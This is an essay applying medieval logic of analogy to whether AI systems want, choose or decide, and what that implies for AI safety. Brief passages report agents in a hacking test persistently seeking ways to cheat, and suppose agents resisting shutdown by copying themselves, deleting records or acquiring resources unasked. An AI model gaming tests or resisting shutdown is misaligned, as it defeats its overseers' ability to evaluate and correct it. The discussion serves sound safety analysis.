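# What it means to say that an AI system wants, decides or has goals, and what follows for safety

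## The dispute over "wanting" and the three ways a word can apply

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe AI systems with verbs normally used for people, saying that a system "wants" a reward, "decides" to search the web or "pursues" a goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. *Learning to Want*, their online supplement to the book, argues that sufficiently capable AIs will tend to want things, meaning that they will steer reliably towards certain outcomes, with or without feelings. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied that a computer only follows its instructions and that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

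The dispute continues, and some people have changed sides. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that when he talked with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. Kolen Cheung reports in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* (2026) that by October 2026 Gowers put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Others object to the whole vocabulary. Amber Sinha, in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), blames "broken metaphors" for both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype.

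In these exchanges, people who call an AI's "wanting" a metaphor seldom make clear what they mean. Medieval logicians and theologians worked for centuries on a similar problem, how one word can apply to very different things, and they drew sharper distinctions than the ones in current use. The AI literature rarely cites them. Applying these distinctions to AI extends them beyond their original purpose, so each application needs its own justification.

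### Same, unrelated and related definitions

On the first page of the *Categories*, Aristotle points out that a man and an ox are both animals, and that "animal" has the same definition for each. A word is univocal when it applies to two things with the same definition, and equivocal when the definitions are unrelated, as with "bank" for the edge of a river and for a lender. In *On the Principles of Nature*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives "dog" as an example of an equivocal word, because it named both the animal that barks and a star.

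Aristotle's own example of an equivocal word is also "animal", applied to a real man and to a man in a picture. The example is strange in English, but according to *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Greek word had two senses, "animal" and "image". Medieval readers, who worked from the Latin, seem not to have known this, and they looked for a likeness between man and picture that would explain the shared name.

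Boethius, the Roman scholar who translated the *Categories* into Latin early in the sixth century, gives a rule for using the test. In his *Commentary on Aristotle's Categories*, he insists on comparing definitions of the shared word. If you define a man as a rational mortal animal and a horse as an irrational neighing one, the definitions differ, but they are definitions of "man" and "horse". "Animal" still means the same in both cases. Conversely, two men named Pyrrhus are both rational mortal animals, but that is the definition of "man", so it doesn't make "Pyrrhus" a univocal term.

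People often make the first of these mistakes about machines. They conclude that "wants" must mean something different for a person and a computer because a person consists of living cells and a computer of silicon. By Boethius's rule, the difference in material shows a difference in meaning only if the material is part of the definition of wanting. It may be, but anyone who thinks so has to argue for it.

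"Healthy" fits neither class. Aristotle writes in the *Metaphysics* that everything healthy is related to health, whether by preserving it, producing it, being a symptom of it or being capable of it. In Aquinas's version of the example, an animal's body is healthy because it has health, its food because it causes health, and its urine because it is a sign of health. These three definitions differ, so the word is not univocal, but they are related because each mentions the animal's health. A word that applies to things under different but related definitions is analogical. This does not mean that it compares those things, as the everyday sense of "analogy" would suggest.

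An analogical word has a primary sense, on which its other related meanings depend. Aquinas writes in *The names of God*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that all the uses refer to one thing, which must appear in the definition of each. For example, a healthy diet is one that causes health in the animal. You can't explain "healthy diet" without mentioning the animal, but you can explain what a healthy dog is without mentioning its diet, so the primary sense of "healthy" is the one that applies to animals. The primary sense need not be the oldest or most frequent meaning.

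A statement can also be true when it uses a word in a secondary sense, as when we call a food healthy. Such statements can also be false, and the difference matters: chocolate is not a healthy food for dogs, and feeding it to them on the advice that it is can harm them. So showing that a word applies to a machine only in a secondary sense would not show that the sentence using it is false, empty or safe to ignore.

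### Why theologians needed the class in between

The *Categories* opens with univocal and equivocal words and has no separate class for "healthy". Boethius made room for one by dividing equivocal words into two kinds. Some are equivocal by chance, like the name Alexander, which belonged to both a son of Priam and Alexander the Great. Others are equivocal by design, because people extended the word for a reason, and Boethius lists four. The things may be alike, as a man and his painted image are. They may have matching relations to other things, as unity is the principle of number and the point is the principle of the line. They may share a source, as medical instruments and medical pigments both get their name from medicine. Or they may point towards one thing, as healthy food does towards health.

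Boethius took this scheme from Greek commentators, chiefly Porphyry, and Enrico Moro argues in *Boezio, commentatore e interprete delle Categorie aristoteliche* (2019) that analogy gradually gained its own place in it, midway between the pure cases. Until the early twelfth century, Latin readers had only two of Aristotle's logical works and a few other texts, including Boethius's commentaries. Then translations from Arabic, above all of Avicenna and Algazel, introduced the idea that a word can apply to one thing in a prior sense and to another in a posterior sense. By the 1220s, according to the Stanford entry, Latin writers were using the word "analogy" for that idea.

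Theologians took it up because they needed to explain how both God and a man like Peter can be called just. They held that God is absolutely simple, so God's justice is not a quality that God happens to possess, as Peter's is. If "just" has the same definition in both cases, God becomes one more thing with properties, a very great creature. But if the two definitions are unrelated, nobody can understand what it means to call God just.

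Aquinas argues that if the words were purely equivocal, nobody could learn or prove anything about God from created things, because the terms of every such proof would change meaning partway through. He also rejects two other readings. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides had taken "God lives" to mean only that God is not like a lifeless thing, and others had taken "God is good" to mean that God causes goodness. Aquinas answers that God also causes bodies, so by the same reasoning one could say that God is a body. He adds that people who say God lives mean more than either reading allows. He concludes that such words are analogical. What they name exists in creatures and, in a higher way, in God, and the two definitions are related but not the same.

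Some of his successors rejected the middle class of words. The nominalists, who denied that natures common to many things exist outside the mind, held that supposedly analogical words were either metaphors or ordinary equivocal words that stood for two concepts. The disagreement also matters for machines, since a critic may say that calling a word analogical only hides confusion about what it means. "Healthy" seems to me a good enough counterexample, though it doesn't show how many other words behave the same way.

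The comparison with AI doesn't depend on whether Aquinas was right about God. In both cases, people learn a word from familiar things, apply it to something very different, and then either assume that everything the word implies carries over or insist that nothing does. AI systems are much easier to investigate, though, because developers can examine them, change them and run them again, whereas theologians held that nobody in this life can see what God is.

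### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers train the function by gradually adjusting billions of numbers in it until it predicts a huge body of writing well. Usually they then train it further on tasks that come with a score, called the "reward", and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. In ordinary use the numbers stay fixed. A prompt is the text the model receives at the time of use, such as the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It changes the output but not the numbers. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software reads commands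 in the model's output, carries them out (for example, by opening a file or running a program), adds the results to the text and calls the model again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds.

The loop turns text into action. Eryk Salvaggio, who thinks the industry relies far too much on talk of intentions, concedes in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026) that a machine whose text executes code has done something real, with or without any intent behind it. Salvaggio adds that designers don't dictate each output, but they do fix the range of possible outputs and decide when and how the system may act.

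When people speak of an agent's goal, they may mean something in the prompt, a tendency left by training, or an instruction in a file that the agent opened. These can mix, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a test of hacking skill and a sizeable share of the tasks were impossible by accident. Cheung writes that training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. Saying that the agents "wanted to pass" covers both the task set by the test and the persistence produced by training, so a developer can't tell from the phrase which one to change.

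### Three questions inside the word "metaphor"

Someone who calls "the agent wants to pass the test" a metaphor may mean that "wants" has a different definition here than it does for a person. They may instead mean that the machine has no desires or feelings and only does arithmetic. Or they may be predicting that the agent will not do what a determined candidate would, such as work around obstacles or steal the answers, and so there is little to worry about.

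What the word means, what the system is and what it will do are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others. Classifying "healthy" as analogical does not tell a vet whether a particular brand of food will keep a dog well, and knowing that a meadow smiles only by metaphor does not tell us whether it will flower next spring. Fortnow's remark that a computer follows instructions is about what the system is, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict what it will do, so the remark and the prediction could both be right.

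Gowers, who changed his mind, says in the passage Cheung quotes that he does not mean "subjectively felt urges", only outward behaviour that one can reasonably regard as fulfilling aims the system has as a result of its training. He sets aside the question of inner life and looks at what the agents did. A critic can fairly complain that ordinary wanting involves feeling and that Gowers has changed the subject. But that complaint is about his use of the word, and if the critic is right, Gowers can choose another word and keep his worry.

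The questions are related, because knowing how a system works is often the best guide to what it will do. This is the sound part of the critics' case. Salvaggio borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, while taking the design stance means predicting it from the purpose the thing was built for. Salvaggio wants to use both, because the design stance shows where the "trying" came from. If facts about an agent's training show that it will stop at the first locked door, those facts are a good reason for calm. But a critic who only says "metaphor" has not supplied them.

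This suggests an order for analysing a sentence such as "the agent wants to stay switched on". The first step is to settle the primary sense of the verb, and the second is to decide whether the sentence uses it univocally, equivocally, analogically or metaphorically. The third is to describe what the system does without using the verb. The last is to check whether the verb keeps one meaning throughout the argument built on the sentence, and whether the evidence supports the description.

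## Fixing the primary meaning of wanting, intending, choosing and deciding

"Wants", "intends", "chooses" and "decides" each need their own primary meaning, because something can meet the definition of one without meeting the definition of another. Writers on AI often switch between these verbs just for variety.

Aquinas is a useful guide because he distinguishes wanting, intending, choosing and deciding. A long section of the *Summa Theologiae* divides human action into separate acts, and he repeatedly asks whether animals without reason perform them too. Readers need not accept his definitions, and a philosopher with another theory of action would start from different ones. But his are exact enough to test whether something performs a given act, and he often applied them himself, to sheep, stones, arrows and clocks.

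### Four verbs and what each requires

Desire requires less than intention, choice or decision. In *Question Twenty-Two* of *On Truth* (*De veritate*), Aquinas says that the Latin verb *appetere*, to desire, means only *ad aliquid petere*, to strive for something. The scholastics therefore used "appetite" for any tendency towards an end, with or without awareness of that end. An objector in the text argues that since nobody says lifeless things take pleasure in what is good, nobody should say that they tend towards it either. Aquinas answers that pleasure includes knowing the good that pleases, but a thing can tend towards something without having any knowledge itself.

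People who say an AI can't want anything because it feels nothing are repeating the objector's argument. They may be right about the English word "want", which often suggests a felt longing that *appetere* does not. But being right about the word doesn't settle whether the machine strives towards anything.

Aquinas's definition does exclude things that have no inner principle inclining them towards an end. A man walking to a place can direct himself only because he knows where he is going. An arrow doesn't know its target, so the archer has to direct it, and he drives it without giving it any inclination towards the target. A stone, as Aquinas understood it, goes down by itself because God gave it heaviness, which is an inner principle. He concludes that things without such a principle, like the arrow, are led to an end but do not tend to it.

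The physics is obsolete, but the distinction is still usable, with or without the theology. A toy car that a child steers to the door by radio is like the arrow. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way back to the charger is more like the stone. A trained language model also seems closer to the stone, since the tendencies that training produced lie in the model's own numbers. (Aquinas adds that a directed thing tends to whatever its director intends, which is far more doubtful of software.)

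Aquinas begins with a similar idea of intention, that to intend is to tend to something, but he then separates the mover from the thing moved. A mover intends an end by arranging a movement towards it, whether its own or another's, and only reason can do that. The thing moved also intends the end in a way, as an arrow does when an archer shoots it. He says that the mover intends "properly and principally", which makes the mover's sense the primary one. The thing moved lacks the thought that the movement will gain the end. An animal goes after its food by natural instinct, he says, and not because it thinks that going will get it the food.

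In *Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas defines choice as taking one thing in preference to another, so there must be several things that the chooser could take. There is no choice if nature has fixed an appetite on one thing, as when fire goes up and not down. Aquinas says that even a sheep that eats one grass and refuses another does not choose, because its appetite inclines by nature to the grass it eats. Nature has fixed the human will too, but only on the good in general. The will remains open between particular goods because reason can find something attractive and something lacking in any of them. A hungry man can therefore choose between two equal portions of food, since he can always consider some further respect in which one is better.

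For Aquinas, choice also concerns means and not ultimate ends. A doctor, as a doctor, doesn't choose health as the aim, and nobody chooses the last end, happiness, which people necessarily will. So the fact that developers gave a system its goal doesn't show that it can't choose, since people make choices without having chosen their own ultimate goal. If a machine can't choose, the reason must lie in how it gets from the goal to the means.

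When someone reasoning about what to do concludes, "this is the thing to do", Aquinas calls that conclusion a decision or judgment. It belongs to reason and comes just before the choice, which belongs to the will, although the will moves in an order that reason has set. (Pope Francis later divided the words differently, allowing machines to choose but not to decide.) In Aquinas's sense, a machine decides if it reaches conclusions by reasoning about means and ends, and we can't tell whether it does so just by looking at which option it took.

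### The same acts in animals

Suppose a woman with a fever wants to be well. She intends to recover, thinks over the remedies, approves of two, judges that one is better, chooses it, tells herself to drink it, and raises the cup. When the fever has gone, she enjoys being well.

Aquinas calls approving of a remedy consent, which differs in practice from choice only when she approves of more than one option. Telling herself to drink is command, in which reason directs someone to do something (*The acts commanded by the will*). Raising the cup is use, which means applying a power, a limb or a tool to its work (*Use, which is an act of the will*). Aquinas limits enjoyment to what a person finds delightful in itself, so in his sense she enjoys her health but not the bitter drink. All of this is voluntary because its source lies in her and she has some knowledge of the end, the two conditions he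 sets in *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*.

The table gives his verdicts on animals that lack reason. The first row comes from *On Truth*, and the others come from the *Summa* articles whose numbers appear beside the acts.

| Act | What the full act requires | Do animals have it? | Aquinas's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire (22.1) | Striving towards something from an inner principle | Fully, and so do stones | Tending needs no knowledge |
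| Voluntary action (6.2) | An inner source and knowledge of the end | Imperfectly | They perceive the end but don't know it as an end |
| Enjoyment (11.2) | Appetite at rest in a known good | Imperfectly | They know particular goods but not goodness in general |
| Intention (12.5) | Directing a movement to an end | Only as moved | Instinct moves them as the archer moves the arrow |
| Choice (13.2) | Preferring one of several possible means | Not at all | Nature fixes their appetite on one thing |
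| Consent (15.2) | Applying one's own appetite to something to be done | Not at all, properly speaking | They have the appetite but no control over it |
| Use (16.2) | Applying a limb or tool to its work | Not at all, properly speaking | They don't know how the limb relates to the work |
| Command (17.2) | Reason directing an action | Not at all | They have impulses but can't direct themselves |

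The table has no row for decision because Aquinas doesn't separately ask in these articles whether animals decide. Decision is a conclusion of reason, so by definition animals can't make one.

In most cases, Aquinas grants an act to animals, in a lesser degree, if it requires only going after something they perceive, and denies it if it requires knowing how a means serves an end. One odd result is that an animal can enjoy its food but can't use its limbs. An objector points out that animals plainly use their feet to walk and their horns to strike. Aquinas answers that they act with their limbs by instinct, without knowing what the limbs are for, and so do not properly use them.

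Engineers speak of "tool use" when a language model calls a search engine or runs a program. By Aquinas's definition, a system literally uses a tool only if it knows how the tool relates to the task. A model can usually write an accurate explanation of that relation, but experiments are needed to find out whether the process that produces the explanation also governs the choice of tool.

### The hound at the crossroads

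The claim that animals can't choose faced a well-known counterexample. A hound chasing a stag comes to a fork with three roads. It sniffs at the first two, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, but not the first or second, and so must have taken the third. Philosophers call this example Chrysippus's dog, after the Stoic. In Aquinas's article, an objector uses it to argue that animals have prudence and can therefore choose.

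Aquinas replies that a mover's power shows in whatever it moves. An arrow flies straight at its target as though it could reason, but the reason directing it is the archer's. He says the same is true of clocks and all the other machines people make. Natural things are products of God's art, as machines are of human art, so the hound's cleverness shows its maker's skill. He adds that animals of the same nature all act in the same way, which he takes as a sign that they don't reason themselves. Oelze (2018), in *Animal Rationality*, a history of medieval theories on the subject, quotes examples from another work by Aquinas, who says that all swallows build their nests alike and all spiders their webs.

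This reply is right that orderly results don't prove that the thing producing them reasons. Oelze compares the hound to a calculator, which solves mathematical problems because a clever engineer designed it. But orderly results don't rule out reasoning either. On Aquinas's own account, God made both people and dogs, and gave people reason, so tracing the hound's behavior back to its maker doesn't settle whether the hound reasons. Likewise, an AI system may or may not be able to reason, and the fact that engineers built and trained it doesn't settle which.

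The arrow is also a poor match for the dog. An arrow keeps to its line even if the target has moved, while a hound that caught the scent on the second road would presumably take that road. Aquinas knew that animals respond to what they perceive. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, also from *On Truth*, he grants them "something like a conditional freedom", because they can do a thing if they judge that it should be done and leave it if they don't. But they can judge only as nature makes them judge, so a sheep that sees a wolf has to fear it and run.

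The argument rests heavily on the premise that creatures of one nature always act alike, which is false of many animals. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, gives the example of birds in the crow family, which learn which other birds steal and change how they hide food when those birds are present. Aquinas's own remarks also count against the premise. He explains training by memory: an animal that remembers past blows obeys its trainer out of fear. So two dogs with different pasts should respond differently to the same command. Elsewhere in *De veritate* he writes that natural appetite, such as a stone's, is always for the same thing, but that animals' appetite is not, because they need many different things. This is consistent with his denial that animals choose only if "fixed on one thing" means fixed at each moment by what the animal then perceives, remembers and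 feels.

Even if the premise were true, it would prove little. Ten good accountants who add up the same column will reach the same total by reasoning, while ten throws of a die give different results without any. With a language model, agreement between copies can depend on a setting. If the software always picks the most likely next word, copies given the same prompt will nearly always agree, and if it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, they will differ. Nobody would say that changing this setting gives the model the ability to reason or takes it away.

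Other medieval writers saw that it is hard to tell from behaviour what kind of cognition produced it. John Duns Scotus, according to Oelze, noted that a man and a dog may both take the shorter of two paths, the man because he has worked out that it is quicker and the dog from sensory appetite alone. Gregory of Rimini thought that nobody could fully know by natural means what sort of cognition animals have, though their behaviour could support probable arguments about it.

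Roger Bacon claimed to have seen a harder case, in which a cat was trying to catch fish in a large stone tank but they kept escaping. The cat pulled out the stopper, let the water drain away and took the fish from the dry bottom. Bacon held that, because animals have no rational soul, the cat only behaved as if it were inferring a conclusion from premises. Oelze objects that this seems to beg the question, since the cat's success is what raised doubts about whether animals lack a rational soul.

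A modern researcher would vary the problem, and the same method suits AI agents. Oelze suggests giving the cat the same task repeatedly, and then other tasks that need planning, to see whether the first success was luck. The hound could be tested by adding a fourth road. If it works by exclusion, it has to sniff at three roads before it can run down the last without sniffing. If it runs down the third without sniffing, it only has a habit of giving up sniffing after two failures, which looks like logic when there are three roads.

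Aquinas also has a better criterion than uniformity. In the article on beasts, he says that freedom depends on the power to judge one's own judgment. Only beings with reason have this power, he says, because they know the grounds on which they judge, while animals judge without knowing why. A language model can write a criticism of its previous answer and then a better answer, which at least resembles judging one's own judgment. An experimenter can delete or alter the criticism and see whether the second answer changes. If it doesn't, the criticism probably had no effect on that answer.

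### De Haan's non-rational versions

De Haan argues that animals have analogous forms of intention, deliberation, choice, execution and enjoyment, which are non-rational and only imperfectly voluntary. De Haan thinks most readers have drawn the wrong lesson from these articles. On their reading, Aquinas denies that animals have anything like each human act he distinguishes, so a single all-purpose "instinct" has to explain everything animals do.

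De Haan's reading fits what Aquinas wrote better in some rows of the table than in others. Aquinas says that animals act voluntarily and enjoy things in an imperfect way, and he gives them intention in a secondary sense. But he says that they are not competent to choose, and that they can't command in any way unless the word is used loosely for any kind of motion. The reading is more convincing as a correction of Aquinas's view than as a description of it. De Haan calls it constructive and admits to lacking the space to demonstrate it from the texts.

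The repair is needed because, as De Haan argues, it is misleading to say that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing. De Haan also finds the reply about the hound too indeterminate to be adequate. The sheep that flees a wolf is an unhelpful example, since most people would do much the same. The wolf is a better example because it distinguishes likely prey from other animals and hunts in a coordinated pack. On De Haan's account, animals pursue a limited variety of goods, all within their environment, but they can prefer one course of action to another and pursue an end flexibly until they reach it. They still don't understand the end as an end, or how their actions serve it, so De Haan agrees with Aquinas that humans are the only animals that are rational agents.

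This allows a description between "it chooses as we do" and "it doesn't choose at all". An AI agent that tries a command, gets an error message and tries a different command is selecting among means, and we can say so without settling whether it reasons.

However, a language model can't simply take the animal's place in the scheme. De Haan holds, following Alasdair MacIntyre and others, that no animal can become a practical reasoner without language. Animals perceive and feel but have no language in this sense. Language models produce language fluently, but people dispute whether the models perceive or feel anything. De Haan treats language as necessary but not sufficient for practical reasoning, so fluency alone doesn't make a model a rational agent. Still, one of the main reasons for denying that animals are practical reasoners can't be applied to language models without further argument.

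### Acting without choosing

Aquinas considers the objection that animals must be able to choose because they desire things for the sake of an end. He replies that not every desire of this kind is a choice. Whether or not the animal can choose, it has the desire and tends to the end.

An animal that can't consent can still act. In the article on consent, Aquinas considers the objection that consent comes before action, so an animal without consent could never do anything. He answers that when an effect can come from several causes, removing one of them need not remove the effect. Fire hardens bricks and cold hardens water, so taking away heat doesn't prevent all hardening. Likewise, an action can follow from consent or from the mere impulse of appetite. So even if someone proves that an AI agent can't choose to delete a company's records, the agent might still delete them.

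The absence of choice may even be a reason for more caution. Aquinas says that a person who acts from passion can resist it, and that animals lack this power. His example in *On Truth* is an angry dog, which has to bark and attack. On these terms, a machine with a tendency but no choice could not itself refuse to act on that tendency, so any restraint would have to come from something else.

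## Telling metaphor from borrowed and shared meaning

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles refunds, and an employee says, "It wants to close every ticket before midnight." Which facts would make this true depends on what she means. She may mean that her manager wants the tickets closed and has set the agent to do it. She may mean that something in the agent works as a desire works in a person, so that it looks for another route when the first one fails. Or she may only mean that it rushes through the tickets like a clerk who is keen to get home. A scholastic logician would class these, in that order, as analogy of attribution, analogy of proportionality and metaphor.

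### Borrowed wants and matching roles

In an analogy of attribution, a word applies to one thing because of its relation to another thing that has the property in the primary sense. Food, for example, is called healthy because it helps keep an animal healthy. A machine "wants" something by attribution if its maker or user wants it and the machine serves that wish. The test is to rewrite the claim about the machine with the person as its subject: "The manager wants the tickets closed by midnight, and the agent is closing them." If the new sentence keeps everything the speaker meant, attribution is enough to explain the use of "wants". If nobody has the wish, the word doesn't apply by attribution.

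Thomas de Vio, an Italian cardinal known as Cajetan, wrote the most influential treatise on the subject. According to *The Logic of Analogy* (McInerny, 1971), he allowed attribution through any of four kinds of cause: an end, a maker or mover, a subject that has the property, or an exemplar, meaning an original that something copies. The exemplar is relevant to language models, which learn from text by people who had desires. If a model writes that it dreads being switched off, the word "dreads" may refer back to the people whose writing the model imitates, even if neither its developer nor its user feels any dread.

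Proportionality compares two relations, as in Boethius's example of the word "principle". *Medieval Theories of Analogy* extends the example from points to springs: a point stands to a line as a spring stands to a river. Both are called principles, and neither gets the name from the other. Aristotle noticed something similar in anatomy, where a cuttlefish's internal shell, a fish's spine and an ordinary bone have matching roles but no common name. For a machine, the claim would be that something in the system stands to its outcomes as desire stands to ours.

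Testing such a claim requires naming all four terms and the relation between them. A person's thirst starts a search for water, sends the person to the kitchen when the bathroom tap is dry, and stops after a drink. Anyone who says in this sense that the agent wants the tickets closed should be able to point to a state of the agent that does the same for closed tickets. The relation has to be specific enough that a machine could fail the test. If any relation of cause to effect counted, a kettle would pass because its switch causes water to boil, and saying that the kettle wants to boil would be uninformative.

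### Cajetan's division and the dispute over Aquinas

Aquinas never devoted a question or an article to analogy in general. He usually introduced it with an example, as though his readers already knew the theory. Cajetan set out to supply that theory in *On the Analogy of Names*, which he finished in 1498.

The treatise distinguishes analogy of inequality, attribution and proportionality. Analogy of inequality covers a word like "body", said of a star and of a stone. The definition is the same, but medieval physics held that the star was a more perfect body. Cajetan admits that a logician would call this word univocal, and he calls the case entirely foreign to analogy. He accepts attribution as analogy in a loose sense only, because just one of the things named, such as the healthy animal, has the quality in itself, and the others are named from something outside them. He appeals to Aristotle's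 Greek to prove that only proportionality is properly called analogy.

McInerny objects to that appeal because Aquinas wrote in Latin and used *analogia* very differently from how Aristotle used the Greek word, so Greek usage can't show what Aquinas meant. McInerny also finds it odd that Cajetan's treatise on analogy opens with a kind that Cajetan says isn't analogy, before explaining what analogy is.

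Aquinas does give different accounts in different texts. In *On Truth* he says that words for God must work by proportionality, because attribution would require a determinate relation between God and creatures. In later works, including the *Summa Theologiae*, he seems to return to attribution and stress that God causes the goodness of creatures. According to *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, some scholars think he found a flaw in his earlier answer, which compares God's relation to his properties with our relation to ours, although the difference between those relations was the original problem. Bernard Montagnes and John Wippel hold that Cajetan departs from the mature Aquinas. Joshua Hochschild replies that Aquinas never changed his mind and used whichever division suited the question he was addressing. Even in Cajetan's lifetime, Sylvester of Ferrara reversed the ranking and made proportionality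 a subdivision of a subdivision of attribution.

The two tests work on sentences about machines whoever is right about Aquinas. Hochschild argues that when a word applies by attribution because one thing causes another, there is always an underlying proportionality between the cause and the effect. If so, one sentence can pass both tests, because the manager may want the tickets closed and the agent may also contain something that works like a want.

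Cajetan's phrase "from outside" describes only how a thing gets its name. Food gets the name "healthy" from the animal, but the vitamins that help keep the animal healthy are in the food. So even if "wants" applies to a machine only by attribution, the machine may have properties of its own that explain what it does.

### The lion, the meadow and the painted animal

Metaphor uses a word outside its proper meaning because of some likeness. In *The names of God*, Aquinas says that calling God a lion means "only that God manifests strength in His works, as a lion in his". Saying that a meadow smiles means that its flowering is beautiful in the way a human smile is. In both cases the word's primary sense belongs to the ordinary thing, the lion or the human face, just as the primary sense of "healthy" belongs to a healthy animal. But food is called healthy because it affects the animal's health,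 while a meadow is said to smile only because it resembles a smile.

Metaphor is harder to separate from proportionality, because Aquinas himself calls the meadow's likeness "proportionate". He distinguishes them by the definition of the word. "Stone" means a material thing, so God, who has no matter, can be called a stone only metaphorically. The meanings of "good" and "living" do not include matter, so these words can apply to God literally, even though people learned them from creatures and use them with a grammar that suits creatures. Dvořák (2021), in *Metaphysical Principles at the Basis of Analogical Predication of God and Creatures*, concludes more generally that the name of a created species or genus applies to God only as a metaphor.

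We can test whether "want" is a metaphor when applied to a machine by listing what the word's definition requires and checking whether the machine lacks any of it. If wanting includes a felt longing, and the machine feels nothing, then "it wants" is at best a metaphor. If wanting means only what Aquinas meant by *appetere*, to strive for something from an inner principle, the same machine may want things literally. Two people who define "want" differently can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether the word is a metaphor.

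A metaphor also keeps part of the word's meaning. Aquinas says that "lion" applies properly to whatever has a lion's nature, and by likeness to those who share something of what the word signifies, such as courage or strength. He says people call a strong man an Achilles in the same way. Someone who heard that God is a lion and answered, "That's only a metaphor, so he isn't strong", would have misunderstood, because strength is the part of the meaning that the metaphor keeps.

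So even if "the agent fights being switched off" is a metaphor, it may still be a true statement about how the agent acts. Leaving aside anger and fear, it means that the agent does things that make it harder to switch off. That claim still has to be checked, and the records of the agent's commands can show whether, for example, it copied itself to another machine. Not every metaphor concerns action, though. The meadow's smile refers to its beauty. A listener therefore has to ask in what respect the agent is like someone fighting, and if the speaker can't name one, there is nothing to check.

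Boethius's example of a painted animal involves a different kind of likeness. According to *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, medieval logicians thought this likeness was more than metaphorical because the picture's outline actually matches that of the living animal. But the likeness has nothing to do with the nature that the word "animal" refers to. Dvořák likewise says that a real person and a painted one share only external, non-essential features.

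A picture resembles its subject more exactly than a metaphor does, but we can infer less about behaviour from it. A painting of a lion can show every tooth, but that doesn't mean the painting will bite. A man whose friends call him a lion has no mane or claws, but if he deserves the name, he will probably stand his ground. Critics who think an AI's talk of wanting is harmless would therefore do better to call it a picture than a metaphor. They would then be claiming that the model produces the sentences a person with wants would produce, but that nothing corresponding to a want affects what it does. That may be true of a particular system, but it is a claim about behaviour and could turn out to be false.

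### Artefacts and their makers' ends

Thomists (followers of Aquinas) have a serious argument that "wants" can apply to machines only by attribution. It starts from Aristotle's view that a natural thing contains the source of its characteristic changes, as an acorn contains the source of its growth into an oak. An artefact, considered as an artefact, has no such source. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's example of a wooden bed. The bed can burn, but only because it is wood. Nothing in the wood is directed towards sleep; the people who make and use the bed supply that end. Similarly, Fourie says, silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but people impose an AI system's ends through design, training and use. If wanting requires an end of one's own, and a machine has none, then any true statement that a machine wants something must be about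 the people behind it.

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, draws on Aquinas to argue for a similar view. Tabaczek grants that people could speak of appetite in AI in the scholastic sense, but holds that an AI system's direction comes from outside it. Tabaczek calls this direction "teleonomy", a term from biology for behaviour that is goal-directed because of a program.

Tabaczek also considers the objection that a system might develop new dispositions that nobody programmed, and that these might count as rudimentary ends of its own. He replies that such dispositions still derive from what engineers put in. He adds that an AI system is a sophisticated assembly of parts without the unity of a living thing, so its goal-directedness remains accidental to it.

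The biological term "teleonomy" does little to support this argument. Ernst Mayr, who popularised the term, applied it to living things. But in a passage that Tabaczek quotes, Mayr says that an individual's purposive action, so far as its genetic code explains it, is "no more nor less purposive" than the actions of a programmed computer. The term therefore puts a wolf's hunting and a computer's calculations in the same class, and Tabaczek has to rely on the Aristotelian doctrine of natures to separate them.

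The point about derivation has a similar weakness. Aquinas holds that a stone gets its heaviness from God, yet he still counts its fall as natural. If getting a tendency from someone else made it external, no creature would have a tendency of its own. The argument therefore depends on the claim about unity, that a stone or a wolf is one thing with one nature and a computer is not. That claim may be right, but an assembly can also behave very steadily, as a clock does, so a person can't predict what an AI system will do just from knowing that it is an assembly.

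Fourie does not conclude that artefacts with borrowed ends are safe. Aristotle held that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, and called this kind of requirement hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and then run it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary to its task even though nobody asked for that. Fourie argues that such instrumental subgoals come with imposed ends and are not malfunctions, so the paper recommends managing them, for example by reducing how far ahead a system plans.

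The word "necessary" may suggest too much here. A house needs bricks, but a forgetful builder may never order them. An AI system will acquire resources only if it can work out that it needs them, or has learned to gather them anyway, and if nothing else in its training holds it back. Hypothetical necessity shows where to look for trouble, and observation has to show whether the trouble is there. (Fourie acknowledges that the empirical evidence on instrumental goals is limited.)

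Mullins (2025), another Thomist, goes further in separating danger from reason. *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes* argues that no machine can ever be rational, because reason is a share in God's being and can't emerge from matter. Mullins contrasts this view with that of Edward Feser and others, who account for rationality mainly through Aristotelian form. Mullins then imagines a planet where snakes have evolved castes, lookouts and coordinated ambushes and have wiped out the human population. The snakes have appetites that respond to what they sense, but they don't reason. Mullins finds no philosophical obstacle to a machine whose sensors and learning algorithms play the same role as the snakes' senses and appetites.

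This thought experiment shows that someone can accept a very strict Thomist account of reason, deny reason to every machine, and still consistently fear what machines might do. It can't show that the machines it describes are likely, and it assumes that an algorithm can stand in for a snake's appetite.

### When training misses the target

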